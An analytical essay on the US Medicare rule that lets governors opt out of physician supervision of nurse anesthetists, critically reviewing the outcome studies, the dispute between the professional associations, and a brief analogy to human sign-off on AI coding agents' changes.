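# What anesthesia supervision opt-out studies teach about relaxing human oversight of AI

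## How nurse anesthetists are supervised in the United States, and what an opt-out changes

Two professions give anesthesia in the United States. Anesthesiologists are physicians who specialize in it. Nurse anesthetists (certified registered nurse anesthetists, or CRNAs) are nurses with graduate training in it. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, has long required hospitals to have a physician supervise the nurse anesthetist. Since November 2001, a governor has been able to lift that requirement statewide by sending a letter, which is called an opt-out. By July 2026, the governors of 27 states had done so. Researchers and the two professions still disagree about whether patients were worse off afterwards.

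### Who gives anesthesia

Nurses were the main providers of anesthesia for almost 150 years, until an influx of physicians had changed the balance by 1986, according to *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010). The paper reports that 37,000 nurse anesthetists gave thirty million anesthetics a year, and that nurse anesthetists made up two-thirds of the anesthetists in rural hospitals. Becker's ASC now puts the number of anesthetics at more than 58 million a year, in *Another state opts out of federal CRNA supervision requirements*. Both totals presumably include cases that nurse anesthetists share with an anesthesiologist, so they are little help in judging how often nurse anesthetists work without one.

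A nurse anesthetist earns a bachelor's degree in nursing, works in critical care for three to five years and then enters a 36-month anesthesia program, the Nurse Practitioner Association of Maryland (2026) told state legislators. An anesthesiologist completes medical school and a residency. The two sides disagree about how much this difference matters. Dulisse and Cromwell held that both professions receive similar training in anesthesia, and that physicians' additional training consists of medical school and residency time in other specialties. Anesthesiologists reply that the training in other specialties is what matters when a patient with several illnesses develops complications during surgery.

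Anesthesia is staffed in three ways: an anesthesiologist works alone, a nurse anesthetist works alone, or the two work on the same case as a care team. A nurse anesthetist working "alone" means only that no anesthesiologist billed for the case. Medicare's rule requires supervision by a physician, who can be the operating surgeon, so nurse anesthetists worked alone in this sense long before any state opted out. In the Medicare claims for 1999–2005 that Dulisse and Cromwell examined, they did so in about one in ten surgical anesthetics in the states that kept the rule.

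They also remark that surgeons now largely defer to the anesthetist during the operation. If so, an opt-out often concerns supervision by a surgeon who has no special training in anesthesia and is busy operating. That is a much weaker check than having an anesthesiologist in the next room, and people on both sides of the argument tend to treat the two as the same.

### From the 1997 proposal to the opt-out rule

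The supervision requirement is in Medicare's conditions of participation, the standards a hospital must meet to take part in the program. The section for hospitals is 42 CFR 482.52. Parallel sections cover critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, and ambulatory surgical centers, where patients go home the same day.

In December 1997 the Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare, proposed letting state law determine who could give anesthesia and how much supervision each profession needed. The proposal was part of a wider rewrite that aimed to drop requirements about structure and process unless evidence showed that they predicted good outcomes for patients. The rewrite drew more than 60,000 comments, about a third of them on the anesthesia proposal.

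The Health Care Financing Administration made the change final on January 18, 2001, in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2001). It had found "no compelling scientific evidence" that a blanket federal requirement led to better outcomes, and none that relying on state licensing would lead to worse ones. This lack of evidence could have supported either policy, but the agency dropped the requirement because, on its principle, keeping it needed justification. Many of the physicians who submitted comments wanted to keep the rule until solid outcome data showed that nurse anesthetists were as safe without it.

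The agency acknowledged gaps in the research. It found no study from the previous ten years that looked specifically at nurse anesthetists working without physician supervision, and it said the studies that commenters cited had not adequately separated the effect of the anesthetist from the effects of sicker patients or better-equipped hospitals. The agency relied instead on how safe anesthesia had become, citing an Institute of Medicine estimate of one death per 200,000 to 300,000 anesthetics, compared with two per 10,000 in the early 1980s. That improvement happened while the supervision rule was in force, so it can't show whether supervision contributed.

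The January rule never took effect. A new administration took office two days later and froze pending regulations. In May 2001, the Health Care Financing Administration issued a notice of the same title that postponed the effective date again, to November 14. The agency wanted time to consider letting governors decide and running a prospective study, which follows patients forward from a planned starting point. Officials had also noticed that some states might have written their own laws on the assumption that Medicare would always require supervision. In those states, repeal could have removed a safeguard without anyone having decided to do so.

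The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the same agency under a new name, published the compromise on November 13, 2001. *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2001) kept supervision as the default but let a governor opt out by sending CMS a letter. In it, the governor has to attest to having consulted the state's boards of medicine and nursing about access to anesthesia and its quality, and to having concluded that an opt-out serves the state's citizens and fits state law. The exemption starts when the governor submits the letter, and a governor can withdraw it just as easily. In Montana, a new governor cancelled the state's opt-out in May 2005 and restored it in June.

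CMS asked governors for no evidence to support an opt-out, and their letters would be "accepted on face value, with no independent CMS scrutiny". Some of the more than 28,500 comments had proposed conditions, such as that an opt-out should materially improve access without materially lowering quality, or that it should stay in place for at least a year. CMS rejected these in favor of flexibility for the states. The first condition would have required someone to define how large a decline in quality counts as material, which no one in the debate had done.

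### The study CMS promised

The government promised to examine the effects of opting out. In July 2001 it suggested either a prospective study by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the federal body for research on health services, or a voluntary registry of cases. Most commenters disliked the registry, since hospitals that volunteer their results are unlikely to be typical. CMS dropped the registry in the November rule and wrote that AHRQ "will conduct a study of anesthesia outcomes" comparing states that opted out with those that had not.

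The American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology (AANA) has kept a running summary of the rule since 2001. The July 2026 edition, AANA's *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt-Outs And November 13, 2001 CMS Rule* (2026), states that "to our knowledge" AHRQ has not yet started the study. AANA is a party to the dispute, but this claim seems safe to believe, because a federal study would have helped one side or the other and somebody would be quoting it. Outside researchers did their own studies instead, beginning with Dulisse and Cromwell's comparison in 2010.

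The study had problems even at the planning stage. When one commenter asked whether patients should have to consent to going without an anesthesiologist, CMS answered that it planned no experiment and would rely on data from the states' existing practices. Others objected that leaving the choice to governors would politicize it and make it harder to assemble a pool of states to study. They preferred an automatic waiver for every state whose law didn't require supervision. CMS saw no evidence that governors in such states would be reluctant to opt out. I think the commenters were right, judging from the list of states below. The states that opted out chose themselves, and the early ones were mostly rural. The rule also imposed no new record-keeping, so no hospital had to record the date a physician stopped supervising.

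### What stays in place after an opt-out

An opt-out removes one federal condition, but state law still applies. Counts of the states that require supervision vary with who is counting and which legal wording they include. The table compares AANA's 2001 figures, as CMS reported them, with those in AANA's 2026 fact sheet.

| States with no such requirement, by AANA's count | 2001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
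| "Supervision", in nursing or medical law | 39 | 45 |
| "Supervision" or "direction", in nursing or medical law | 31 | 38 |
| "Supervision", counting hospital licensing law too | 30 | 40 |
| "Supervision" or "direction", counting hospital licensing law too | 20 | 33 |

Anesthesiologists argued in 2001 that only one state, New Hampshire, let nurse anesthetists practice without physician oversight. A 1998 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which CMS treated as neutral, put the number at 18. Much of the gap comes from the many states that require "collaboration" with a physician, which anesthesiologists count as oversight but AANA does not count as supervision. On AANA's broadest count, at least 18 states have no supervision requirement in their nursing or medical law and have not opted out of the Medicare rule. In those states, the Medicare rule may be the main source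 of the supervision requirement. Elsewhere, a state's own law can still require physician involvement after the state opts out.

California opted out in 2009, but for some fifteen years its nurse anesthetists' association and the state's health department disagreed about what that changed. The association has long taken the opt-out to mean that its members may practice independently. According to JD Supra, the department insisted that nurse anesthetists work under the order of a physician, dentist or podiatrist, in guidance that followed critical inspections of hospitals, including two in Modesto.

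A hospital or surgery center can still require supervision after a governor opts out, and CMS made clear that it would never force a facility to stop. The surgeon also stays in the room. Medicare still requires all its patients to be under a physician's care, so an opt-out ends the surgeon's formal duty to supervise the anesthetist but not the surgeon's responsibility for the patient.

Dulisse and Cromwell pointed out that an opt-out can affect patients only if it changes who gives the anesthesia or who checks it, and only if the new arrangement has different results from the old. An opt-out letter doesn't guarantee either. *The 27 states where CRNAs don't need physician supervision* (Becker's ASC, 2026) describes Proliance Surgeons, a surgical group in Seattle that switched to using only nurse anesthetists in 2025. Washington State had opted out in 2003, but the group switched because its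 anesthesiologists had decided not to renew their contract.

### The count in 2026

| Period | States, in the order in which they opted out |
|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | Iowa, Nebraska, Idaho, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Kansas, North Dakota, Washington, Alaska, Oregon, Montana, South Dakota, Wisconsin |
| 2009–2012 | California, Colorado (partial until 2023), Kentucky |
| 2020–2024 | Arizona, Oklahoma, Utah (partial), Michigan, Arkansas, Wyoming (partial), Delaware, Massachusetts |
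| July 2026 | Vermont, Ohio |

Guam, a US territory, opted out in 2016. The partial opt-outs cover only small or rural hospitals. Vermont's governor sent his opt-out letter on July 2, 2026. The passage from it in *Vermont opts out of physician supervision of CRNAs* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) contains little beyond the attestations that the rule requires. Ohio followed on July 10. A state law that took effect on June 8 had already replaced "supervision" with collaboration, and the governor relied on that law to tell CMS that the federal requirement was "no longer needed" (Paone, 2026, *Ohio becomes 27th state to opt out of physician supervision of CRNAs*).

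Washington, DC seems to have taken the same two steps. A 2024 law ended the requirement that nurse anesthetists collaborate with a physician (AANA, *Washington DC Patients Now Have Increased Access to Affordable, Quality Anesthesia Care*, 2024). In August 2026, Mayor Muriel Bowser had a pending request for a Medicare opt-out. On September 21, the association credited her with removing "antiquated barriers" (AANA, *Washington DC Removes Barriers to Timely Surgical Care*, 2026), which very probably means she opted out. The District is not a state, so its decision doesn't change the count of 27.

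The federal government could also repeal its supervision rule, which would make opt-outs unnecessary. In early November 2026, CMS proposed cutting requirements for all 21 types of provider it pays, which would save about $320 million a year (Gayed, 2026, *CMS Wants to Stop Making Nursing Home Buyers Tear Out Old Rooms*). Gayed (2026) singles out hospital provisions on staff training and obstetric care in *The Emergency Training Rule Costs Hospitals $173 Million a Year*. It is unconfirmed whether the proposal would also change 42 CFR 482.52.

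During the COVID-19 pandemic, CMS waived the physician supervision requirement where a state's emergency plan allowed. Nursing groups asked CMS to make the waiver permanent in the *APRN Letter to CMS on Waivers*. Any comparison of states that includes those years must account for the waiver, because it lifted the federal requirement in some states that had never opted out.

### What the two associations want

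AANA wants the federal requirement removed. It calls the rule "onerous and unnecessary" in a letter to the head of CMS, and it says the rule survives because anesthesiologists want to protect their pay. In its comments on regulatory burdens, AANA cites as evidence studies that found no difference in complications between anesthesia arrangements, or in outcomes between states that opted out and states that did not.

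The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) wants physicians to lead anesthesia care everywhere. In *Opt-out states and physician-led anesthesia care explained*, Beck (2026), who chairs the ASA's task force on state advocacy, called the opt-out a failed experiment that undermines patient safety. He also argued that an opt-out does not change practice unless state law also changes. ASA (2026) promoted the piece.

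Beck's two claims are hard to reconcile. If opt-outs alone don't change practice, they can hardly have done much harm. AANA has a related problem, because if little changed after states sent their opt-out letters, finding no harm in those states is little evidence of how safe it is for nurse anesthetists to work unsupervised.

### The parallel with AI

Software companies use coding agents, AI systems that write and change programs with little help. As a precaution, they often have an engineer read and approve the agent's change before it goes into the released product. This is an example of human sign-off, where a person must approve an AI system's output or action before it takes effect.

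In both anesthesia and coding, a capable worker does the job and an expensive person checks it. The check usually turns up nothing, so someone proposes dropping it, which leads to the same argument as in 2001 over who has to prove what. This parallel is an inference, since the anesthesia researchers were not writing about AI, and it is inexact. A supervising surgeon is nearby and can step in but doesn't approve each dose beforehand, whereas the engineer has to approve the coding agent's work before it goes ahead. Also, a nurse anesthetist is one licensed individual, while a company may run thousands of copies of the same agent, all with the same blind spots.

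### Some terms for reading the studies

The problem that the agency complained of in 2001 is called confounding, which is a difference between two groups, other than the one under study, that also affects the outcome. If anesthesiologists work mostly in big city hospitals and nurse anesthetists mostly in small rural ones, any difference in their patients' death rates may partly reflect differences between the hospitals.

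Case mix, meaning how sick the patients are and how difficult their procedures are, matters most here. Researchers can estimate it roughly from billing records, because payers assign each anesthetic a number of base units for its complexity. In Dulisse and Cromwell's examples, a thyroid biopsy counts 3, a cardiac catheterization 8, and a reconstruction of the windpipe and bronchi 18. Base units describe only the procedure, so a frail patient and a fit one having the same biopsy both get 3.

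Many of the studies report an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. If 20 of 1,000 patients die in one group and 10 of 1,000 in the other, the odds are 20 to 980 and 10 to 990, and the ratio is about 2. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that are plausible given the data. When a headline says a study found no harm, most people don't realize that the result could be an odds ratio of 1.0 with an interval from 0.6 to 1.7, which is compatible with odds of death 70 percent higher.

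Difference-in-differences is the standard method for judging a policy that some places adopted and others didn't. It subtracts the change over time in the places that didn't adopt the policy from the change in the places that did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deaths per 1,000 surgical patients fall from 30 to 26 in the states that opted out, and from 32 to 27 over the same years in the other states. The drop is 4 in the opt-out states and 5 in the others, so the estimated effect of opting out is one extra death per 1,000 patients, even though the death rate there fell.

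The estimate is valid only if death rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. If hospitals in the first group were slower to adopt a new surgical technique, the extra death may be due to that delay rather than to the change in supervision. The figure is also an average over all patients in the state, including those in hospitals where the governor's letter changed nothing.

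## Deaths and complications before and after states opted out

Dulisse and Cromwell, two health economists at the Research Triangle Institute, compared deaths and complications in fourteen states before and after each governor's opt-out letter and found no detectable rise. Their 2010 paper seems to be the only published study to have made this comparison. AANA paid for it, and nurse anesthetists and anesthesiologists have argued over it ever since. The result deserves some weight, but less than the title *No Harm Found* suggests, because few of the patients in the sample had surgery after an opt-out and the opt-out states already differed from the rest of the country.

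### How the study worked

Dulisse and Cromwell used Medicare claims from 1999 to 2005 for a 5 percent sample of beneficiaries, including hospital claims and separate claims from physicians and other suppliers. They studied hospital admissions for surgery and excluded ambulatory surgery centers because they doubted that claims could reliably measure deaths and complications there.

The files gave dates only by quarter. If a patient had two hospital stays in one quarter, the researchers couldn't tell which stay an anesthetist's bill belonged to, so they dropped the patient. This matters because a patient who went home after surgery and came back three weeks later with a complication would often be left out of the data entirely.

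This left 741,518 surgical discharges. Roughly a third had no anesthetist's bill, mostly because the procedure often doesn't need an anesthetist (placing pacemaker leads, for example). The researchers removed these, except at hospitals that do their own billing for nurse anesthetists' work. They also removed stays where the anesthetist seemed to have billed a quarter early. Of the remaining 481,440 hospital stays, 412,696 were in states that kept the supervision rule and 68,744 were in the fourteen states that opted out.

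Of those 68,744 stays, 41,868 took place before the state had opted out. All of the study's evidence about what happened after an opt-out therefore comes from the other 26,876 stays, less than 6 percent of the sample. A 2010 press report, HospiMedica's *Patients Not Harmed from Unsupervised Nurse Anesthetists*, wrongly described all 68,744 as coming from states where the law did not require supervision. The length of follow-up also varied. Six states had three full years of data after opting out and five more had two, but South Dakota and Wisconsin had less than one.

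The first outcome was death in the hospital from any cause. The second was a complication, which the researchers identified with seven of AHRQ's patient safety indicators:

- complications of anesthesia itself
- death in a patient whose diagnosis rarely kills
- failure to rescue, meaning that a patient died after developing a complication
- a lung collapsed by medical treatment
- metabolic disturbances after surgery
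- respiratory failure after surgery
- a reaction to a transfusion

Each of these is uncommon, so the researchers recorded only whether a patient had any of them. A transfusion reaction that the patient recovered from counted the same as a failure to rescue.

They then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome vary with one factor while holding others constant. They sorted the stays into nine groups, by who gave the anesthesia and by whether the state had kept the rule, had yet to opt out or had already opted out. They controlled for the patient's age, sex and race, the procedure's base units, indicators for the ten diagnosis groups with the highest mortality, and a time trend, because surgery was getting safer everywhere. In states that kept the rule, mortality fell from 3.1–3.5 percent in 1999 to 2.2–2.8 percent in 2005, depending on who gave the anesthesia.

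With the national trend removed, comparing an opt-out state's figures before and after it opted out is close to a difference-in-differences analysis, but the controls listed in the paper don't include an indicator for each state. Wisconsin, which opted out in June 2005, contributed more than six years of data from before it opted out and about half a year from after, while Iowa contributed three years from before and four from after. If the two states' hospitals have always had different death rates, some of the apparent change over time comes from the different mix of states in the before and after groups.

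The table gives the resulting odds ratios, which compare each group with patients of anesthesiologists working alone in states that kept the rule. That reference group has a value of 1.

| Who gave the anesthesia | Deaths: rule kept | Deaths: before opt-out | Deaths: after opt-out | Complications: rule kept | Complications: before opt-out | Complications: after opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
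| Anesthesiologist alone | 1.00 | 0.797 | 0.788 | 1.00 | 0.824 | 0.818 |
| Nurse anesthetist alone | 0.899 | 0.651 | 0.689 | 0.992 | 0.798 | 0.813 |
| Care team | 0.959 | 0.708 | 0.565 | 1.067 | 0.927 | 0.903 |

The published table marks which ratios differ significantly from 1 but gives no confidence intervals. This is a serious omission in a paper whose main finding is that there was no effect, because readers can't tell how large an increase in deaths the data would still allow.

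### Why opt-out states looked safer beforehand

The "before" columns of the table show lower odds of death in the future opt-out states than in other states, although the same federal rule applied to both at the time. The odds were 20 percent lower for anesthesiologists working alone, 28 percent lower for nurse anesthetists working alone (0.651 divided by 0.899), and 26 percent lower for care teams. The opt-outs can't have caused these differences, because they hadn't happened yet.

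Dulisse and Cromwell acknowledged that some unobserved difference must explain the gap and suggested that it was geographic. The opt-out states were more rural and mostly in the West and Midwest, and rural hospitals refer their hardest cases to big urban centers with experienced surgical teams. If a patient from a small town in Idaho is referred to a hospital in another state and dies there, the death is counted in that state. Patients' measured characteristics explain little of the gap. In 2005, age, sex and base units were nearly the same in both groups of states. Only race differed much, with African Americans making up 1 or 2 percent of patients in the opt-out states and 7 to 11 percent elsewhere.

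So after the regression adjusted for everything available, differences of 20 to 28 percent remained that had nothing to do with opting out. Any effect of the policy was probably much smaller. Someone who looked only at the period after the opt-outs would have found that patients of nurse anesthetists working alone had 23 percent lower odds of dying in opt-out states than in other states, and might have concluded that dropping the rule saves lives. Data from before the policy protects against this mistake.

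### Two readings of the same table

Dulisse and Cromwell compare "before" with "after" within each row. For nurse anesthetists alone, the odds ratio for death rose about 6 percent, from 0.651 to 0.689. For anesthesiologists alone, it fell from 0.797 to 0.788. They found no statistically significant difference in deaths between the two periods, and the complication figures changed little.

The row for nurse anesthetists alone comes closest to testing the supervision rule. Most of these patients would have had no anesthesiologist in either period, so an opt-out could remove only the surgeon's supervision. If that supervision had been saving many lives, the effect of losing it should have appeared in this row.

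Alexander Hannenberg, then president of ASA, read the table differently. In Becker's ASC's *ASA President Offers 6 Observations on Study of CRNAs as Sole Provider*, he compared the 6 percent rise for nurse anesthetists alone with a 20 percent fall for care teams, from 0.708 to 0.565, and called it a "disturbing trend". Dividing the first change by the second (1.058 by 0.798) gives about 1.33, so the odds of death for patients of nurse anesthetists alone rose by about a third relative to care teams in the same states. Neither the paper nor Hannenberg's table includes this calculation from the published ratios, and the paper reports no test of it.

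There is a decent argument for comparing nurse anesthetists working alone with care teams in the same opt-out states. An opt-out doesn't remove supervision from patients who have an anesthesiologist on the case, and the care teams share the same surgeons, hospitals and any improvements that reached the region in those years. If surgery in these states was becoming safer faster than in the country as a whole, steady outcomes for nurse anesthetists working alone could hide harm. Similarly, if a company stops requiring human sign-off on a coding agent's changes in the month it upgrades the agent, the defect rate might stay level even though it would have fallen sharply with the reviewer still in place.

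Even so, the one-third figure is probably noise. Dulisse and Cromwell report that none of the before-and-after changes in mortality was statistically significant, including the care teams' 20 percent fall. The change for nurse anesthetists working alone should be even less certain because they handled fewer cases, and the ratio of the two changes is less certain than either one. If the care teams' fall only just missed significance and the other change was equally precise, the confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.96 to 1.8. The real interval is very likely wider.

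The yearly death rates also vary too much to support a fine comparison. For anesthesiologists working alone in opt-out states, the adjusted rate fell from 3.82 percent in 2004 to 1.32 percent in 2005, though anesthesia did not become two-thirds safer in a year. For nurse anesthetists working alone in those states, the rate rose from 1.76 percent in 1999 to 3.01 percent in 2001, before any opt-out could have had much effect, and was back down to 2.03 percent in 2005. Whether their rate rose or fell therefore depends on which earlier year is used for comparison. The nurse anesthetist group had 2,310 patients in 2005, so a rate of 2.03 percent is about 47 deaths.

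The result also depends heavily on the comparison group. The relative rise in deaths for nurse anesthetists working alone is 7 percent when they are compared with anesthesiologists working alone instead of care teams. Their relative rise in complications compared with care teams is about 5 percent. A real loss of safety should have shown up more consistently. At a death rate of 2 percent, a one-third increase would also mean about seven extra deaths per 1,000 patients, which is hard to attribute to the loss of supervision by a surgeon who was busy operating.

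A change in which patients the care teams treated could have produced the pattern, even if no one's care got worse. Care teams handled a shrinking share of cases in the opt-out states. If the patients who moved to other arrangements were sicker than those who stayed, the care teams' results would have improved for that reason alone. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

### The recommendation and the anesthesiologists' objections

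Dulisse and Cromwell recommended that CMS let nurse anesthetists in every state work without supervision by a surgeon or an anesthesiologist, without requiring a letter from the governor. They expected this to free surgeons from legal responsibility for anesthesia given by others and to make care more cost-effective. Opting out could have harmed patients only if it changed who gave the anesthesia and the new arrangement led to worse results. They argued that their data supported neither.

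If practice barely changed, though, the steady death rates are weak evidence about the safety of working unsupervised. The authors had to compare the patients of different kinds of anesthetist instead, a much weaker design because hospitals don't assign patients to anesthetists at random. They conceded that state-level analyses "cannot completely answer" whether unsupervised practice meaningfully increases patients' risk.

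People who promoted the study were less careful. RTI International's *Nurse Anesthetists Working Without Doctor Supervision Provide Safe Care* turned a lack of evidence of harm into the statement that working unsupervised "does not put patients at increased risk". AANA's president, James Walker, went further, saying in Mayer's *Study* (2010) that the opt-out states had given nurse anesthetists a chance to prove their safety "beyond a shadow of a doubt". The following spring, Jordan, AANA's senior director of research, wrote in *Studies Support Removing CRNA Supervision Rule to Maximize Anesthesia Workforce* (2011) that the evidence had shown repeal to be harmless to patients.

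In its official response, quoted by HospiMedica, ASA called the study "an advocacy manifesto masquerading as science". Hannenberg called it "purchased junk science", according to Becker's ASC's *Controversial CRNA Study Discussed in Healthcare Blog of The Hill*. ASA's *Summary of research studies comparing anesthesia professionals* (2016) reports that Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, rated the study at high risk of bias because of who paid for it. The paper states that its authors alone were responsible for the data, analyses and conclusions. ASA has also funded research on this question, including two of the four opt-out studies in its *MFTM Research Summary February 2021 Update* (2021). A paper's funding is a good reason to examine it closely, but doesn't show where it went wrong. Hannenberg's most interesting criticism was based on the paper's own table.

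His objection about case mix has more substance. He argued that anesthesiologists get the more complex procedures and the sicker patients within each procedure, so nurse anesthetists ought to have dramatically better results, and merely equal ones are troubling. The researchers did adjust for base units, and each additional unit was associated with a 7 percent higher risk of death, so base units captured some real differences in risk. They believed that further measures of complexity would not change the results qualitatively, but they didn't test this. The listed controls include no measure of a patient's heart disease, diabetes or general frailty, and the Medicare files lacked ASA's own scale of patients' physical condition.

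*Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, a review written for the debate in Britain's National Health Service, describes the true outcome as "almost impossible to ascertain" because adjusting for patient factors is difficult. That seems right for comparisons between anesthetists but too pessimistic for comparisons over time. If nurse anesthetists had healthier patients both before and after an opt-out, the difference mostly cancels out. It distorts the before-and-after result only if it changed when the state dropped the supervision rule.

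Hannenberg also objected that the study counted deaths from all causes and complications of the surgery as well as of the anesthesia. Using the Institute of Medicine's estimate of the anesthesia death rate, he calculated that the whole sample would contain about two such deaths, far too few for any conclusion about mortality. This is a strong point, but it also undermines his claim of a disturbing trend in deaths, since a sample that small can't show one.

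Defenders of the study could reply that an anesthetist can also save patients from complications that the anesthesia didn't cause, and that a count of deaths from all causes includes such patients when they die. ASA relies on this idea when it cites research from Pennsylvania that found more deaths after complications when no anesthesiologist directed the case. AANA objects that the differences in mortality in that research are too big to come from anesthesia, as Hannenberg did about the 2010 study. Each association thus accepts deaths from all causes as evidence when the result supports its position.

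ASA also questions what "unsupervised" means in the study. It argues that the billing code overstates how often nurse anesthetists work independently, and that a surgeon is still present in opt-out states. Both points weaken the claim that the study tested anesthesia without a physician. They matter less for the recommendation to repeal the federal rule, because a surgeon would still be present after repeal. Having no anesthesiologist on call would be a bigger change for a hospital than the one the study examined.

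Hannenberg told Mayer that the authors' claim about cost was an "obvious falsehood", since Medicare pays the same amount whoever gives the anesthesia. Jordan cited a simulation by the Lewin Group, a consulting firm, in which a nurse anesthetist working alone cost 25 percent less than the next cheapest arrangement. Hannenberg was referring to what Medicare pays, while the simulation estimated what it costs to provide the service. The simulation provides no evidence about safety because, as ASA pointed out, it assumed the same quality of care in every arrangement.

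Some anesthesiologists objected to how the question was framed. *All attendings residents should read this article by the ASA*, a forum repost of an ASA newsletter article, argued that a lack of data showing that nurses need supervision doesn't prove that they can do without it. It added that a randomized trial would be unethical and that insurance actuaries would eventually find the true answer in their loss records. The point about missing data is correct, but it applies equally to the claim that supervision saves lives, so the argument returns to the 2001 dispute over which side has the burden of proof.

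### Complications under different state laws

Brighita Negrusa, Paul Hogan and colleagues published the other large study, *Scope of Practice Laws and Anesthesia Complications*, in *Medical Care* in 2016. State scope-of-practice laws determine what a profession may do and under whose oversight, and they vary independently of the Medicare opt-out. According to AANA, the researchers analyzed 5.7 million commercial insurance claims from 2011 and 2012. They tested whether the odds of an anesthesia complication depended on how restrictive the state's law was, or on whether a nurse anesthetist, an anesthesiologist or both gave the anesthesia.

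Neither factor made a detectable difference. The researchers concluded that there was "no statistically significant difference in the risk of anesthesia complications" between more and less restrictive states. *Effect of practice restriction, physician supervision on anesthesia patient safety* (Mathias, 2016) reports that complications did vary significantly with patients' characteristics, their other illnesses and the procedure. This is reassuring about the claims data, because data too crude to register any risk would have missed those differences too. It also indicates that the study took account of patients' other illnesses, which the 2010 regression did not.

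The Lewin Group conducted the study, according to *Battle Lines Drawn*. Hogan had also led the firm's cost simulation, which AANA funded. AANA appears to have funded the 2016 study as well, since in defending the research it describes it as "funded by the AANA".

The study has more than ten times as many cases as Dulisse and Cromwell had, so it should be much better at detecting small differences in complications. But it compares states with different laws over the same two years, with no earlier period to show how those states already differed. The 2010 figures show how badly this can mislead. Before any policy changed, the future opt-out states already had death rates that measured patient characteristics couldn't explain. If states with looser laws tend to be rural and send their hardest cases elsewhere, their easier cases could hide a moderate harm from those laws. Better adjustment for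 how sick patients were makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The patients also differed. Commercial insurance mostly covers people under 65, who are less likely than Medicare patients to have several serious illnesses and presumably less likely to need rescuing. A finding about their complications doesn't directly apply to deaths among people in their seventies and eighties.

The result is strong evidence of safety only if the confidence interval rules out a sizable increase in complications. When complications are very rare, even millions of cases may not rule one out, and AANA and Mathias give neither the complication rate nor an interval in their summaries. Juan Quintana, AANA's president at the time, nevertheless said in *Battle Lines Drawn* that practice restrictions and supervision requirements "have no impact on anesthesia patient safety". The researchers made the more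 modest claim that they had found no significant difference.

### Later opt-outs and the pandemic waiver

Thirteen states have opted out since 2009, and no study seems to have compared deaths or complications before and after any of those decisions. Both associations have a strong motive to cite a newer outcome study if one exists, and their publications suggest that none does. When ASA collected research on opt-outs in 2021, all four studies dealt with access to care or its cost. ASA (2019) complained that a new review by nurse anesthetists and AANA staff cited no new studies. AANA's comments on regulatory barriers still rely on the 2010 and 2016 papers and the Cochrane review, and when Beck called opt-outs a failed experiment in 2026, his example was a hospital inspection.

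The recent opt-outs would be harder to study than the early ones. Utah, Michigan and Arkansas sent their letters in 2022, according to Becker's ASC, when the pandemic waiver had already relaxed the federal requirement. A researcher would have to go back to 2019 for a supervised baseline, and the pandemic would fall between the two periods being compared. Ohio changed its state law only about a month before its opt-out, so researchers couldn't use claims data to separate the effects of the two. Vermont and Ohio also sent their letters less than half a year ago, so there is little data from either state yet.

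The waiver CMS issued in early April 2020 might have provided the largest test. The firm Anesthesia Business Consultants took it to mean that every state had become an opt-out state, according to *CMS temporarily relaxes physician supervision rules for CRNAs* in Becker's ASC. States that had opted out years earlier could have served as a comparison group, since the waiver changed nothing for them. But hospitals postponed ordinary operations that spring and treated COVID-19 patients, so the people having surgery were very different from those a year before. Researchers would have needed to find hospitals where supervision stopped and follow them into months when surgery was closer to normal.

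No such study seems to exist either. AANA sponsored research on the period, but Newswise describes it as a mixed-method study of the pandemic's impact on nurse anesthetists' practice, which is a different subject from patient outcomes. The evidence for lifting the restrictions came from before the pandemic. *More States Lift Barriers for Nurse Anesthetists During COVID-19* quotes a supporter who cited RTI's "landmark national study", whose newest data were from 2005. In November 2020, seven months after the waiver began, the Department of Health and Human Services asked the public whether to make it permanent. ASA celebrated the number of people who wrote in opposition in *Thousands Comment in Support of Maintaining Medicare Physician Supervision* (2021).

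## Whether opting out changed who gave anesthesia, access to surgery and cost

An opt-out can affect patients only by changing who gives the anesthesia or who supervises it. Researchers have found little sign that opt-outs gave nurse anesthetists more cases of their own, and nobody seems to have measured how often supervision stopped. The studies of access and cost compare places where a governor opted out with places where none did, without measuring how many patients the opt-out affected.

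### Who gave the anesthesia

The table shows what percentage of the surgical anesthetics in Dulisse and Cromwell's Medicare sample each type of provider gave, for three of the study's seven years. Iowa was the first state to opt out, in December 2001, so the first two columns for each group cover the period before the policy.

| Who gave the anesthesia | Opt-out states: 1999 | 2001 | 2005 | Other states: 1999 | 2001 | 2005 |
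|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse anesthetist alone | 17.6 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| Anesthesiologist alone | 40.7 | 42.0 | 42.8 | 47.3 | 45.3 | 41.5 |
| Care team | 41.7 | 37.8 | 34.7 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 46.5 |

Between 1999 and 2005, the share of cases that nurse anesthetists handled alone rose by 4.9 percentage points in the opt-out states and by 5.0 in the others. The difference-in-differences is −0.1 points, so opting out doesn't seem to have sped up the increase.

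The estimate is less precise than it looks. The sample had only about 10,000 surgical stays a year in the opt-out states, so chance alone could shift the result by a little over a point in either direction, and probably by more, since patients in the same hospital tend to get the same kind of anesthetist. The estimate also depends on the years compared. It is −0.5 points from 2001 to 2005 but +1.1 from 2001 to 2004. A one-point shift could therefore easily have gone unnoticed, though a five-point jump would have been obvious.

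Dulisse and Cromwell also pointed out that the share grew by 71 percent in the other states and by only 28 percent in the opt-out states. The difference is mostly due to the low starting share in the other states, so it doesn't show that opting out held back nurse anesthetists' independence.

The care-team figures fit less well with the idea that opting out changed nothing. The care-team share fell 7.0 points in the opt-out states and rose 0.7 in the others, a relative fall of 7.7 points. The share for anesthesiologists working alone had a relative rise of 7.9 points, and these were the two largest changes in the table. But more than half of the care-team fall came by 2001, before the policy could have caused it. It would also be odd if freeing nurse anesthetists from supervision led more anesthesiologists to work without them. An older regional trend is a more likely explanation, though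 the paper reports no test of it.

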